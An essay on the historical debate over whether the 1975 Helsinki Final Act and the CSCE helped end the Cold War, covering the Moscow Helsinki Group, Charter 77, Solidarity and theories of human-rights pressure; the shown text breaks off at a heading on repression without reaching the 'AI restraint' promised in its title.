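# Did the Helsinki process help end the Cold War? The causal debate and its lessons for AI restraint

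## What was the CSCE, and which outcomes is it said to have caused?

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) was a negotiation among 35 states on both sides of the Cold War. It began with preparatory talks in Finland in November 1972 and produced its founding document, the Helsinki Final Act, on 1 August 1975. Further conferences continued through the early 1980s, when East-West relations were bad, and in November 1990 the participating states' leaders met in Paris to mark the end of the Cold War. In 1995 the CSCE became a permanent body, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The term "Helsinki process" refers to the Final Act and the meetings held under it until 1990.

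Communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed between the Helsinki and Paris summits, and scholars dispute how much the CSCE contributed. Peter and Wentker (2012), in *Die KSZE im Ost-West-Konflikt*, describe the dispute as one between a "Helsinki myth" and a "Helsinki effect". The word "myth" comes from the historian Timothy Garton Ash, who attributes the upheavals of 1989 to economic and social strains inside the communist countries and to the courage of their opposition movements, with Western policy a second-rank or third-rank factor. The "effect" is the thesis of the political scientist Daniel Thomas, who argued in 2001 that the Final Act's human-rights norms contributed directly to the fall of communist rule. The dispute is partly about evidence, but a good deal of it arises because writers on the end of the Cold War are explaining different things.

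### Who took part, and what they wanted

The United States, Canada and nearly every European state of the time took part; the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library lists Albania and Andorra as the absentees. *KSZE* (Scherbakowa, Bange and colleagues, 2025) counts seven participants from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, fifteen from NATO and thirteen from neither. East and West Germany took part as separate and equal members. The neutral countries mattered more than their size suggests because they helped bring about the conference and then mediated between the blocs.

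Moscow had wanted a European security conference since the 1950s, because no peace treaty had confirmed its territorial gains from the Second World War and a conference could come close to doing so. NATO governments rejected the early proposals, including one in 1954 that excluded the United States. They came to accept the idea around 1970. By then the Soviet leadership had agreed to American participation, NATO had adopted a policy of pairing defence with an offer to negotiate, and West Germany had begun signing treaties with its eastern neighbours that settled the German question in practice.

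In return for confirming the territorial status quo, Western negotiators asked the Warsaw Pact states to commit publicly to human rights and basic freedoms. The West Europeans pressed for this harder than Washington did. According to the US Helsinki Commission's *The Helsinki Process* (2016), the State Department under Henry Kissinger still objected after the signing to giving human rights more weight in relations with Moscow.

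Members of the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, read the full text shortly before the signing and feared that it would invite foreign interference in Soviet domestic affairs. According to Scherbakowa and colleagues, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko persuaded them that the humanitarian passages were empty words that nobody would take seriously. If those passages later weakened communist rule, the leaders who approved them did not expect it.

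### What the Final Act contained

Negotiators sorted the agenda into three groups of subjects, which they called baskets. (Some accounts, the Ford Library's among them, count four; the extra one is usually the arrangements for follow-up meetings.) Basket I dealt with security. It opened with ten principles for relations between states, which the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (1975) listed in this order:

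1. sovereign equality
2. refraining from the threat or use of force
3. inviolability of frontiers
4. territorial integrity
5. peaceful settlement of disputes
6. non-intervention in internal affairs
7. respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms
8. equal rights and self-determination of peoples
9. co-operation among states
10. fulfilment in good faith of obligations under international law

Several of these principles are in tension. Principle III gave Moscow its inviolable frontiers, but Principle I allows states to change frontiers "by peaceful means and by agreement", which left room for German unification. Principle VI forbids intervention in another state's internal affairs, and Soviet diplomats could quote it whenever a Western government raised the case of a political prisoner, while that government could cite Principle VII, on human rights, in reply.

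Principle VI could also be used against Moscow. It binds states "regardless of their mutual relations", so it covers allies as well as adversaries. On its face, that ruled out the Brezhnev Doctrine, the Soviet claim of a right to intervene in allied states where socialist rule was under threat. The Final Act leaves these conflicts unresolved, giving all ten principles equal weight and requiring states to interpret each in light of the others.

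The rest of Basket I consisted of confidence-building measures, which use exchanges of information and observers to make military activity easier for other states to interpret without reducing any forces. The 1975 measures were modest, and the text describes them as voluntary. States would announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, or as early as possible for exercises arranged at short notice. They would give the purpose, area and duration of the manoeuvres and the strength of the forces taking part. A country whose territory extended beyond Europe, such as the Soviet Union, was expected to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontier. Each host decided whether to invite foreign observers and how many. Notice of other troop movements was optional. A conference in Stockholm adopted stricter rules a decade later.

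Basket II covered trade, industry, science and the environment. States promised practical steps, such as publishing economic statistics and letting foreign firms open offices, but they left much of this undone because market and planned economies differed so much. Basket II figures little in the causal debate.

Basket III held specific humanitarian promises of easier travel and contact between people across the divide, freer access to information, and exchanges in culture and education. Writers often call it the human-rights basket, which is slightly wrong because the general pledge to respect human rights is Principle VII, in Basket I.

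The Final Act was not a treaty. Its signatories wrote into it that it was "not eligible for registration" under Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, under which governments register treaties. The OSCE's *Helsinki Summit 1975* calls the commitments "politically binding". A government that broke them could expect to be criticized and to lose some standing, but not to be taken to court.

Instead of legal enforcement, the Final Act had two procedural clauses that turned out to matter. One required every signatory to publish the text and make it known as widely as possible, and the Soviet authorities printed it in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, where Soviet citizens could read what their government had signed. The other scheduled a meeting in Belgrade in 1977, where the states would discuss how far they had kept their promises and decide whether to meet again.

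The conference worked by consensus, so a text passed only if no state objected. This made drafting slow and the wording hedged, because any one country could hold up the other 34. It also meant that no East European government could say afterwards that a Western majority had imposed Principle VII on it.

### From Helsinki to Paris

The consultations of November 1972 produced a set of recommendations, nicknamed the Blue Book, on how to run the conference. Foreign ministers adopted it the following July, and their experts then spent almost two years in Geneva drafting the Final Act. Three follow-up meetings reviewed compliance and negotiated new commitments, while the Stockholm conference dealt only with military measures.

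| Years | In the CSCE | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–75 | Preparatory talks from November 1972; foreign ministers in Helsinki, 3–7 July 1973; drafting in Geneva, 18 September 1973 to 21 July 1975; leaders sign the Final Act, 1 August 1975 | West Germany completes its treaties with its eastern neighbours, 1973 |
| 1977–78 | Belgrade follow-up meeting | East-West relations worsen |
| 1980–83 | Madrid follow-up meeting | Soviet troops enter Afghanistan, December 1979; martial law in Poland, 13 December 1981 |
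| 1984–86 | Stockholm conference on confidence-building and disarmament | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader, 11 March 1985; Reykjavik summit with Ronald Reagan, October 1986 |
| 1986–89 | Vienna follow-up meeting | Treaty abolishing intermediate-range nuclear missiles, 1987; Gorbachev's speech at the United Nations, 7 December 1988 |
| 1989 | Vienna meeting closes | Solidarity wins the Polish elections; the Berlin Wall opens, 9 November; George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev meet at Malta, 2–3 December |
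| 1990 | Paris summit, 19–21 November, adopts the Charter of Paris | Settlement on Germany, 12 September; unification, October |
| 1991 | | Warsaw Pact dissolves, 1 July; coup against Gorbachev fails, August; the Soviet Union ends, December |

The process produced few results for ten years. Disagreement between East and West dominated the Belgrade meeting. Peter and Wentker recall that after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland, many people believed the Final Act had lost whatever effect it once had. Almost all the outcomes in the right-hand column then occurred within six years, and the Stockholm and Vienna meetings reached agreement in the same period.

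This timing could reflect the delayed effect of slow-working norms, but causation may also have run from Gorbachev to the CSCE. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives an example in *Explaining the Cold War's end*. At Stockholm in September 1986, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections, a concession without precedent in East-West arms control. Gorbachev and his supporters had used the shock of the Chernobyl nuclear accident that April to push it through. In that case, the forum recorded a change that had begun in Moscow. We can't tell from the dates alone how typical it was.

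### Five outcomes that often pass for one

"The end of the Cold War" is shorthand for several events with different participants. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow in those years, distinguishes three events in a lecture he gave there, *Окончание «холодной войны»* ("The End of the Cold War") (Matlock, 2019): the end of the Cold War itself, the Communist Party's loss of control over the Soviet Union, and the break-up of the Soviet state. He calls them "connected, but separate". A somewhat different division works better for judging the CSCE, because its supporters make claims about Eastern Europe, Germany and the absence of war.

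The end of superpower confrontation is the point at which Washington and Moscow stopped treating each other as military enemies. Even participants disagree about when that was. Matlock, in the Carnegie Council's *Ambassador Jack Matlock on the 1991 Soviet Coup Attempt* (2011), dates it to 7 December 1988, and Evangelista prefers the same date. In a speech to the United Nations that day, Gorbachev promised "freedom of choice" to every state, including Moscow's socialist allies, and said that the Soviet army would shrink by half a million men whether or not the West made cuts. Reagan left office a few weeks later believing the confrontation was over. His successor, Bush, ordered a policy review and was not convinced until he met Gorbachev at Malta. The political scientist William Wohlforth dates the end to 1990, when the Soviet Union credibly agreed to give up its military position in central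 Europe.

If the Cold War ended in 1988, the event to explain is a decision by one government, made before any East European regime had fallen. An end date of 1990 adds the crowds and elections of 1989, in which human-rights movements could have played a larger role.

The fall of communist governments in Eastern Europe involved different actors: opposition movements, demonstrators, and party leaders who had to decide whether to shoot, negotiate or resign. In Poland, Solidarity won 99 of the 100 seats in the new upper house. Adam Roberts (1991), in *Civil Resistance in the East European and Soviet Revolutions*, gives the main credit to largely non-violent popular action. Thomas's thesis also concerns this outcome. Easing the superpower rivalry was not enough to bring it about, since the détente of the early 1970s had done so and left all these governments in place.

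German unification was a diplomatic settlement. East Germany's collapse made it possible, but the two German states and the four wartime allies still had to agree on terms, including whether a united Germany could belong to NATO. Principle I of the Final Act was relevant to both unification and NATO membership, since it allows peaceful changes of frontier and affirms each state's right to join an alliance or stay out of one. Wohlforth's *Cold War Endgame* reflects the distinction between this settlement and the Soviet collapse by covering them in separate chapters.

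The leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus made the immediate decision to dissolve the USSR in December 1991, acting against Gorbachev. The American government had not been working for this. According to Matlock, Washington hoped Gorbachev would form a voluntary federation of all the republics except Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The Soviet break-up is therefore poor evidence for any theory that the West deliberately brought it about, whether through military pressure or by promoting human rights.

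The largely peaceful course of events describes how the other four outcomes came about, and it needs its own explanation. Weak regimes can still fight, as Romania's security forces did in December 1989, so the regimes' weakness doesn't explain why most of them didn't fight or why Moscow didn't intervene for them. On the Soviet side, Andrew Bennett finds in *Condemned to Repetition* that the information Soviet leaders and experts had been exposed to divided them into rival schools as much as their material interests did, and that this helps explain how Gorbachev's side prevailed over a powerful military-industrial establishment. In *The End of the Cold War*, the historian Thomas Blanton warns against "retrospective determinism", the assumption that a peaceful ending was the only one possible because it happened.

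### Kinds of cause

The claim that the CSCE "helped" end the Cold War is vague unless we specify which of four kinds of cause we mean.

A necessary cause is one without which the outcome could not have happened. For example, Matlock claims in the Wilson Center's *The Fifteenth Anniversary of the End of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet Union could not have ended as it did if the Cold War had not ended first. A sufficient cause produces the outcome whatever else happens. The CSCE was not sufficient for any of the five outcomes, since it was in full operation when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan and when the Polish government imposed martial law.

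A contributory cause is one of several that together produced the result, and without it the pressure for change would have been weaker or come later. An enabling cause makes a change easier, more likely or less violent once something else has started it. The frontier clause of Principle I, for example, gave nobody in Leipzig or Bonn a reason to want a single German state, but when they did want one, an agreed rule already allowed it. The serious debate about the CSCE is mostly over whether it was a contributory cause, an enabling cause or neither, and the answer may differ among the five outcomes.

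### How to test a causal claim

The obvious test of a causal claim is to ask whether the outcome would still have occurred without the supposed cause if everything else had stayed the same. Evangelista applies this test to the Soviet economy, asking whether Gorbachev would have used force in Eastern Europe had there been no economic crisis.

The test is harder to apply to the CSCE than it looks, because something else might have taken its place. Without the Final Act, Soviet dissidents could still have appealed to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which some of them thought was the better text. A fair comparison sets the Final Act against the next-best instrument and counts the Act's publication in *Pravda* and its follow-up meetings as part of what the CSCE added.

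A worse problem is overdetermination, which occurs when more than one cause would have been enough to produce an outcome alone. If two marksmen hit the same target at the same instant, the target would still have been hit without either one, so a simple counterfactual test counts neither as a cause. By the late 1980s the Soviet Union had a failing economy, an unwinnable war in Afghanistan and a leader who disliked nuclear weapons. Perhaps two of these would each have been enough for a retreat. If so, either one may have contributed to the retreat even though it would have happened without that one.

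Process tracing deals with this by breaking a theory into the sequence of links it predicts, such as who had to know what and who had to persuade whom, and checking each against documents and testimony. Some evidence provides a hoop test, which a theory must pass to survive, although passing proves little. The economic decline explanation passes easily, since Soviet leaders did worry about the economy. But they had also worried about it under Khrushchev and Brezhnev, so Evangelista thinks the general claim explains too little until someone makes it more specific.

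Other evidence is a smoking gun, which strongly supports a theory if it is found. One theory of the 1988 troop cuts was that Soviet generals wanted a pause in which to modernise their forces. The smoking gun would be a document in which officers argue for such cuts, but Evangelista reports that nobody has found one. Its absence does not refute the theory, but it counts against it more when, as here, many of the relevant records are open and point to civilian officials instead.

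The opening of the Berlin Wall on 9 November 1989 shows how a causal explanation can be checked step by step. If communist governments fell because Moscow withdrew its protection, Soviet leaders should have given notice of this, the East European rulers should have believed them, Soviet troops should have stayed in barracks, and the East German leadership should then have given way. Gorbachev told the allied leaders in November 1986 not to count on Soviet intervention, and he said much the same to the world in December 1988. *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc* describes the allied leaders' horror when they realized that no military help would come. The troops stayed in barracks. Only the last step is doubtful, because the same work finds that the Wall opened as much by accident as by design. Soviet restraint therefore explains why nobody reversed the opening, but not its timing, which was largely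 accidental. A Helsinki explanation of the same night would need its own steps, such as East Germans relying on CSCE commitments and officials holding back because of them.

### Which explanation addresses which outcome

Evangelista groups the academic theories into four families. Realists, including Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth, stress the balance of economic and military power and treat Soviet policy as an adjustment to relative decline. Others stress ideas, particularly the New Thinking of Gorbachev and his advisers, which emphasized mutual security and the renunciation of force. The remaining two families focus on coalitions inside Soviet politics and the psychology of individual leaders. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because all four mainly explain Soviet foreign policy, while Thomas and Roberts mainly explain what happened inside Eastern Europe.

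| Explanation | Outcome it chiefly addresses | What it leaves to be explained |
|---|---|---|
| Human-rights norms and the groups that invoked them (Thomas) | Fall of communist governments | Why Moscow let its allies fall |
| Civil resistance (Roberts) | Fall of communist governments | Why similar protests had failed before |
| Soviet economic decline (Brooks and Wohlforth) | End of superpower confrontation | Why earlier economic trouble had not led to a similar retreat |
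| Gorbachev's choices and New Thinking (Evangelista, Matlock) | End of superpower confrontation; peaceful course | Why East Europeans used their freedom to remove communist rule altogether |
| Western military pressure | End of superpower confrontation; in popular versions, dissolution of the USSR | Why the Soviet military resisted the cuts |
| Confidence-building measures | Peaceful course | What started the changes |
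| Diplomacy among the two German states and the four wartime allies | German unification | Why East Germany collapsed |
| Action by the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus (Matlock) | Dissolution of the USSR | Why the central government had become too weak to stop them |

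## How could human-rights promises weaken communist governments?

When the Final Act placed respect for human rights beside non-intervention, most observers expected non-intervention to prevail, according to LeBlanc's (2002) review of *The Helsinki Effect*. They had good reason, because governments had adopted many human-rights texts since the Universal Declaration of 1948 and, LeBlanc adds, authoritarian rulers usually deflected complaints by objecting to interference in their internal affairs. Anyone who credits the Final Act with weakening communist rule has to explain why its human-rights promise turned out differently from the earlier ones.

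### Thomas's argument

Daniel Thomas's explanation is a chain of six links:

1. Communist governments signed because they wanted other things from the West, chiefly recognition of the post-war frontiers and more trade.
2. They published the text at home, as it required.
3. Citizens quoted it back to them and recorded violations.
4. The citizens' reports reached Western journalists, legislators and diplomats.
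5. Western delegations raised the violations at follow-up meetings, so a political trial at home became an embarrassment abroad and an obstacle in other negotiations.
6. Repression therefore became more expensive. Governments that wanted to keep the benefits of détente sometimes held back, and independent groups used the room to organise and multiply.

This can work even if no official believes in human rights. The government only has to want something from the West and dislike being seen to break a promise it signed. Thomas is a constructivist in international relations, meaning he thinks shared norms can change what states want as well as what they can get away with. He would therefore also expect some officials to come to accept the norms, an idea he pursued in a 2005 article on Soviet reformers, but the six links do not depend on this.

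Thomas (2001) argues in *The Helsinki Effect* that the Helsinki norms gave opposition groups a common platform and made one-party government harder to sustain. He also argues that they helped keep the changes of 1989 largely peaceful and helped end the Cold War. The six links most directly explain the fall of the East European governments. To explain the end of the superpower confrontation, the argument needs a further link between the dissidents and Soviet foreign policy.

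In *The Helsinki accords and political change in Eastern Europe* (1999), Thomas treats Helsinki as one of several causes of 1989 and grants that its effect ran deeper and lasted longer in some countries than in others. Later tributes are often vaguer. The Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point*, for example, credits the Final Act with having "contributed to trends" that ended communist rule, which is hard to disprove. Thomas's account is more useful because it specifies who had to do what, so evidence could show that one of those steps didn't happen.

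Thomas interviewed dozens of officials and activists from the United States, Western Europe, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union, and used the papers of both governments and opposition movements. Such interviews are good evidence of what the activists intended and how they got their reports out, but weaker evidence of how much their work mattered, since people who risked prison for a cause have strong reason to believe that it made a difference. The communist governments' own records are a better check on the activists' influence.

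In this argument, a few dozen people whom the government could imprison at will put pressure on it through what Sikkink and Margaret Keck call a "boomerang". Citizens who get nowhere with their own government look for allies abroad, and those allies persuade international organisations or powerful states to press the government from outside. Risse and Sikkink explain in a 1999 essay, reprinted in Risse's *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations* (2017), that foreign allies supply access, information and sometimes money, and amplify demands that the government could otherwise ignore. The CSCE suited this tactic unusually well because it gave dissidents 34 other governments to write to, a text that all of them had signed, and a date on which they would meet to discuss it.

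### The Moscow Helsinki Group

The Soviet leaders' motives for signing are fairly well documented. They wanted settled frontiers, and they were exchanging raw materials such as natural gas for Western machinery and entire factories, a trade Bernd Rother describes in the collection by Scherbakowa and colleagues. After Gromyko reassured the Politburo about the humanitarian passages, its members decided to discuss them only vaguely at home and hoped nobody would notice them. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote in 1995 that Brezhnev had expected to keep domestic reactions under control. Dobrynin knew by then how wrong Brezhnev had been, so he may have remembered him as more confident than he was, but his account fits how the authorities handled publication.

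The Soviet authorities printed the Final Act in *Izvestia*, the government newspaper, and in *Pravda*, with a print run of 20 million. Translations into other Soviet languages and a pamphlet followed. The historian Sarah Snyder, in her essay for the same collection, cites an American congressman who was in Moscow that week. He found the physicist Andrei Sakharov and Anatoly Shcharansky, a Jewish activist whom the authorities had barred from emigrating, astonished and delighted to see the full text in a Soviet newspaper. Lyudmila Alexeyeva, who later helped found the Moscow group, recalled that readers were learning for the first time that their government had international obligations on human rights.

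Sakharov, Shcharansky and Alexeyeva were already dissidents when they read the Final Act in the newspaper. John Crowfoot's notes to the English text of *Goals of Helsinki Groups* (Andropov, 1976), a report by the head of the KGB, list the Action Group, the Human Rights Committee and a Soviet section of Amnesty International among the organisations that came before the Helsinki groups. The Final Act therefore can't explain why the Soviet Union had dissidents, though it may explain why they changed their methods.

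Some dissidents did not want to appeal to the Final Act. They feared that doing so would make the regime's hypocrisy respectable, since nobody expected a communist government to keep such a promise. In his Nobel lecture in December 1975, Sakharov argued that turning the provisions into more than declarations would take a long and persistent struggle. The physicist Yuri Orlov then spent two months discussing with other dissidents how to do this. They hoped to escape a futile cycle in which the police arrested someone, friends protested, and the police arrested the friends. Orlov proposed taking the government at its word and offering to help it comply. He called the new organization the Public Group to Promote Observance of the Helsinki Accords in the USSR.

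The KGB knew of the plan, so the founders announced the group quickly, on 12 May 1976, in Sakharov's apartment with a Western journalist present. Orlov then hid for two days, until he heard the news on foreign radio, so that his arrest wouldn't draw attention away from the announcement. On 15 May the KGB told him that the group was illegal and that he had no right to question whether the Soviet government was complying with the Final Act.

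The founding statement shows that the group had the follow-up meetings in mind from the beginning. In the translation in A Chronicle of Current Events' *Moscow Helsinki Group* (1976), the members hoped that governments would consider their information "at all official meetings" envisaged by the Final Act. They also called on citizens of the other signatory countries to form their own groups. The activists' own words from the time therefore document this link in Thomas's chain, since the group cited the Final Act and organised itself around its procedures.

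The Moscow Helsinki Group collected complaints, verified them and wrote them up by subject. According to the Helsinki Commission's *A Thematic Survey of the Documents of the Moscow Helsinki Group* (1981), the first statement gave the members' names and addresses, so both citizens with grievances and the KGB knew where to find them. Orlov estimated that two or three people a day came to him, among them religious believers from Ukraine and the Caucasus and workers from the Baltic republics. The group's first document covered the trial of Mustafa Dzhemilev, who campaigned for the Crimean Tatars' return to Crimea, and the second covered the authorities' practice of cutting off telephone lines. Later documents covered emigration, fair trials, the treatment of political prisoners and the abuse of psychiatry.

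The members didn't expect to persuade the Soviet leadership, so they wrote for foreigners. In the early months they made 35 copies of each document, sent 34 by registered post to the Moscow embassies of the other CSCE states, and addressed the last to Brezhnev. They also gave the documents to Western correspondents, and Shcharansky, who spoke fluent English, handled much of that contact. The American stations Voice of America and Radio Liberty then broadcast news of the group into the Soviet Union, which brought the group more complaints.

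In Washington, the main recipient of the reports was the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, usually known as the US Helsinki Commission, a body of legislators and executive-branch officials that Congress created in 1976. Orlov helped to inspire the commission, which later publicised his group's work. Millicent Fenwick, a Republican congresswoman, met him when she visited Moscow with a delegation soon after the Helsinki summit. He later recalled suggesting to her that the West should use the Final Act to press the Soviet government and check on its compliance. Fenwick went home and introduced the bill that set up the commission, and the House passed it by 240 votes to 95.

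The commission held hearings, sometimes with exiled dissidents as witnesses, and compiled a large study of compliance. It also translated many *samizdat* documents, the typescripts that dissidents copied and circulated illegally, and passed them to other CSCE governments. This is direct evidence that the reports reached Western officials.

### What the KGB made of it

Whether the reports made repression more damaging to the Soviet government is harder to establish. The best evidence comes from Yuri Andropov, who led the KGB and had no reason to overstate the dissidents' importance. In December 1975, before the group existed, he briefed the Politburo on dissent after the French and Italian communist parties had criticised Soviet repression. The National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016) summarises his figures: 860 political prisoners, 63,108 people who had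 received "prophylactic treatment" from the KGB between 1971 and 1974, and hundreds of thousands of people he considered hostile. Andropov recognised that repression hurt foreign opinion of the Soviet Union, but he concluded that the authorities would have to go on jailing dissidents. Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official who later advised Gorbachev, noted in his diary that the briefing was meant to justify that policy.

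His first report on the Moscow group reached the Politburo six months after the group was founded. He accused its members of trying to cast doubt on Soviet sincerity about the Final Act and of seeking official recognition from the United States. A later KGB report warned that the group could seriously damage Soviet interests, particularly by circulating documents that undermined the government's claim to be complying. This is close to what Thomas's theory predicts, because the KGB was worried about being exposed for violating a standard that Moscow had signed. Security services tend to exaggerate the threats they fight, so the warning is better evidence that officials could use the damage as an argument inside the Soviet government than it is of how large the damage was.

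The authorities let the group operate for nine months, during which it issued 18 documents. No published order shows that they held back for the sake of foreign opinion, and the KGB had monitored and harassed the members from the start (National Security Archive 2006). In January 1977, Andropov proposed measures against Orlov and three other leading monitors, and the arrests began in February. Snyder thinks the authorities wanted to stop the flow of reports before the Belgrade meeting that autumn. If she is right, the meeting made it more embarrassing to arrest the monitors, but also more embarrassing to leave them free to supply Western delegations with evidence. Thomas's causal chain requires the embarrassment of arresting them to be the greater of the two, which it was not in Moscow in early 1977.

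At Belgrade the American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, broke with diplomatic custom by raising individual cases by name, and the American delegation in Madrid did so more persistently. Naming people made it harder for Soviet diplomats to answer with generalities, but East Germany and other communist states brought teams of international lawyers to argue for a socialist conception of human rights. The Helsinki process survived Belgrade, with a second review due in Madrid in 1980. But *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* (Snyder, 2009) describes the outlook for the monitors after Belgrade as far bleaker, because their governments were suppressing them.

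The spread of independent groups is better documented than any increase in official restraint. Mykola Rudenko founded a Ukrainian Helsinki group on 9 November 1976 after hearing about the Moscow group on foreign radio, and his group said it was answering the Moscow group's call. Lithuanian activists announced theirs in Orlov's apartment less than three weeks later. Groups in Georgia and Armenia followed, and Václav Havel told Orlov in 1990 that the Soviet committees had significantly influenced the founders of Czechoslovakia's Charter 77. These groups spread because people imitated an example, which they could do without the government becoming any gentler first.

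### From denial to concession

Since repression continued after the first boomerang throw, the argument needs some account of how pressure could succeed later. Risse and Sikkink supply one with what they call the "spiral model", in which repeated throws push a government through five phases:

- Repression. The domestic opposition is too weak to challenge the government, and little happens until foreign activists gather enough information to put the country on the international agenda.
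- Denial. The government rejects the criticism as interference in its internal affairs. The model counts this as progress because a government indifferent to the norm wouldn't bother to reply.
- Tactical concessions. The government frees some prisoners or tolerates some protest to regain aid or standing. It does so cynically, but the opposition uses the opening.
- Prescriptive status. The government accepts the norm as valid, in its laws and in its arguments.
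- Rule-consistent behaviour. Officials follow the norm as a matter of routine, whatever they personally believe.

The hardest step is getting a government to move from denial to concessions. Risse and Sikkink argue that this depends on how strong the foreign network is and how vulnerable the government is to pressure, because it needs aid or values its reputation. They add that governments nearly always underestimate the consequences of their concessions, as the Politburo had with the Final Act.

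The Soviet case fits the model, except that the Soviet government had endorsed the norm at the highest level before the campaign against the government began. It therefore couldn't easily deny that the norm was valid. Instead, on 15 May 1976, the KGB denied Orlov's right to check compliance. The government made a recognisable tactical concession in 1986, when it released Orlov from internal exile and sent him to the United States as part of the settlement of a spy scandal and the preparations for the Reykjavik summit. In 1990 a Russian court annulled his conviction. It found that his writings had criticised state bodies for failing to comply with international agreements on human rights, and that such criticism was not a crime. The ruling is an example of prescriptive status because a Soviet-era court treated the agreements as a standard by which citizens could judge the state.

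But both events happened under Gorbachev, when other causes could also explain them. Risse and Sikkink acknowledge that a government can interrupt the spiral by arresting the few leaders on whom a young movement depends, but they expect this to delay the process more often than end it. During a delay of almost a decade, economic trouble or a change of leader could produce the same result. The model also becomes difficult to refute if it allows a delay of any length.

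Its emphasis on vulnerability is more helpful, because we can use it to predict when Western pressure will fail. Criticism threatens a government only while that government has something to lose. By 1980 Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, détente had largely collapsed, and Moscow had fewer Western favours to protect. By this reasoning, the authorities should once again have had less reason to avoid repression, and that year they banished Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky. The CSCE may therefore have restrained Soviet conduct best when relations were already fairly good, which limits how much it could have done to improve them.

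### The text or the network?

Thomas and Snyder agree on most of the events but emphasise different causes. For Thomas, the Final Act changed which subjects states could legitimately raise with each other, and activist networks grew up around the new norm. Snyder's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011) starts with the activists. She argues that their transnational network made human rights a central element of East-West diplomacy and influenced governments on both sides. Reviewing the book, Arie Bloed, the editor of a journal on security and human rights, takes it for granted that the CSCE played a part in ending the Cold War and reads Snyder as making an additional claim about advocacy.

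Her case is strongest for the period after the Belgrade meeting, when the Soviet monitors were in prison or exile and others had to continue their work. Goldberg told the US Helsinki Commission that America needed a private committee like the one in Moscow, and he helped to obtain $400,000 from the Ford Foundation to run it for two years. The founders of the new committee, Helsinki Watch, expected it to report on abuses in time for the Madrid meeting, but the meeting lasted for years and the organisation became permanent.

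Helsinki Watch lobbied Western and neutral delegations in person, which few activists from Eastern Europe could do. It relied heavily on research by the Moscow group and its counterparts. It also tried to make individual prisoners known to the American public. The cover of its report for the tenth anniversary of the Final Act showed Orlov smiling in 1977, before his arrest, and worn out in exile seven years later. In July 1979, during a public ceremony in New York, its staff telephoned the Moscow group and spoke briefly to Yelena Bonner, one of the group's founders, before someone cut the line. Robert Bernstein, the chairman of Helsinki Watch, told the audience that the persecution of the monitors had done more than anything else to draw the world's attention to Soviet and Czechoslovak abuses.

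Snyder argues that the network succeeded because its members had specific information, conveyed it through personal stories, enlisted influential people, and reminded governments of what they had signed. A campaign on almost any subject could use the first three methods, but the fourth depends on the Final Act. This list therefore implies that the text explains part of the network's success and organisation explains the rest.

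If Thomas is right that the published norm mattered more, groups should have appeared wherever citizens could read it, even without foreign help. If Snyder is right that the network mattered more, they should have appeared where there were contacts and broadcasts. The Moscow group supports Thomas's theory, since Orlov and his colleagues founded it before any Western organisation devoted itself to Helsinki monitoring, and the Western press at first paid it little attention. The Ukrainian group supports both theories, because Rudenko had the text but acted after hearing a foreign broadcast. Poland seems to fit Snyder's theory better. Jeri Laber, the director of Helsinki Watch, met members of the opposition organisation KOR in Warsaw in September 1979 and suggested that they form a Helsinki monitoring group. By her account, they began organising one at once, four years after their government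 had signed the Final Act.

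## Does the record of dissent and repression bear out the Helsinki effect?

The Helsinki effect is a claim about the whole Soviet bloc over fourteen years, and it implies three testable predictions. Organised dissent should have grown after 1975. Governments should have faced more serious consequences for repression. And countries where people made more use of the Final Act should have changed sooner.

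### Did dissent grow?

In the Soviet Union, dissent grew for a few years and then shrank. Eleven people founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, and when the KGB arrested members, others took their places. Scherbakowa and colleagues describe how specialised groups formed around it to defend religious believers and disabled people and to investigate the abuse of psychiatry. By September 1982 the group had issued 195 documents, but only three of its members were still free in the country, and they announced that they could not go on.

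The best-known opposition groups in Poland and Czechoslovakia formed within eighteen months of the Helsinki summit. The timing fits Thomas's thesis, but the events that prompted the groups to form fit it less well.

In June 1976 Polish workers went on strike over food prices, and the authorities beat, sacked and jailed many of them. That September fourteen people, most of them intellectuals, founded the Workers' Defence Committee (KOR) to find money and lawyers for the workers' families. Brier (2014), in *From Dissidence to Neoliberalism?*, argues that the founding had nothing to do with the CSCE, and that Sakharov's Nobel Peace Prize had excited the same circles far more than the Final Act had. Peter and Wentker nonetheless describe KOR as borrowing its methods and organisation from the Moscow group. Both accounts could be right. By Brier's telling, Polish activists had looked up to the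 Soviet rights campaigners since the early 1970s, so they could have copied Orlov's group without caring much about the Final Act.

Charter 77, a Czechoslovak declaration of January 1977 and the loose movement around it, has a better claim to be a product of Helsinki. Even here, the trigger was domestic, a government crackdown on Prague's underground musicians. Brier notes that the organisers decided to protest before they decided to invoke international documents, and that the text relies mainly on the United Nations covenants of 1966, mentioning the Final Act as a confirmation of them. But the name refers partly to the Belgrade meeting due that year, and Jiří Hájek, a former foreign minister and one of the first spokesmen, saw the CSCE as a tremendous opportunity. About 240 people signed at the start, and fewer than 2,000 had signed by 1989, in a country of some 15 million.

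Solidarity, the Polish trade union that emerged from the strikes of August 1980, had about ten million members at its height, several orders of magnitude more than all the other movements combined. Its founders' first demand cited an International Labour Organization convention on free trade unions. The union's Brussels office later said that negotiators had also used the Final Act to argue for legalising Solidarity. The office's head, Jerzy Milewski, told an interviewer in 1983 that the Act had helped a great deal in organising the union, but he had just met the US Helsinki Commission, whose support he wanted, and so had reason to overstate the Act's role.

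Dissent grew, and in Moscow and Prague the Final Act influenced how people organised and when they spoke. It had much less influence on what they were angry about. The opposition was by far the strongest in Poland, where it was the least connected of the three to the Helsinki text.

### Did repression become costlier?

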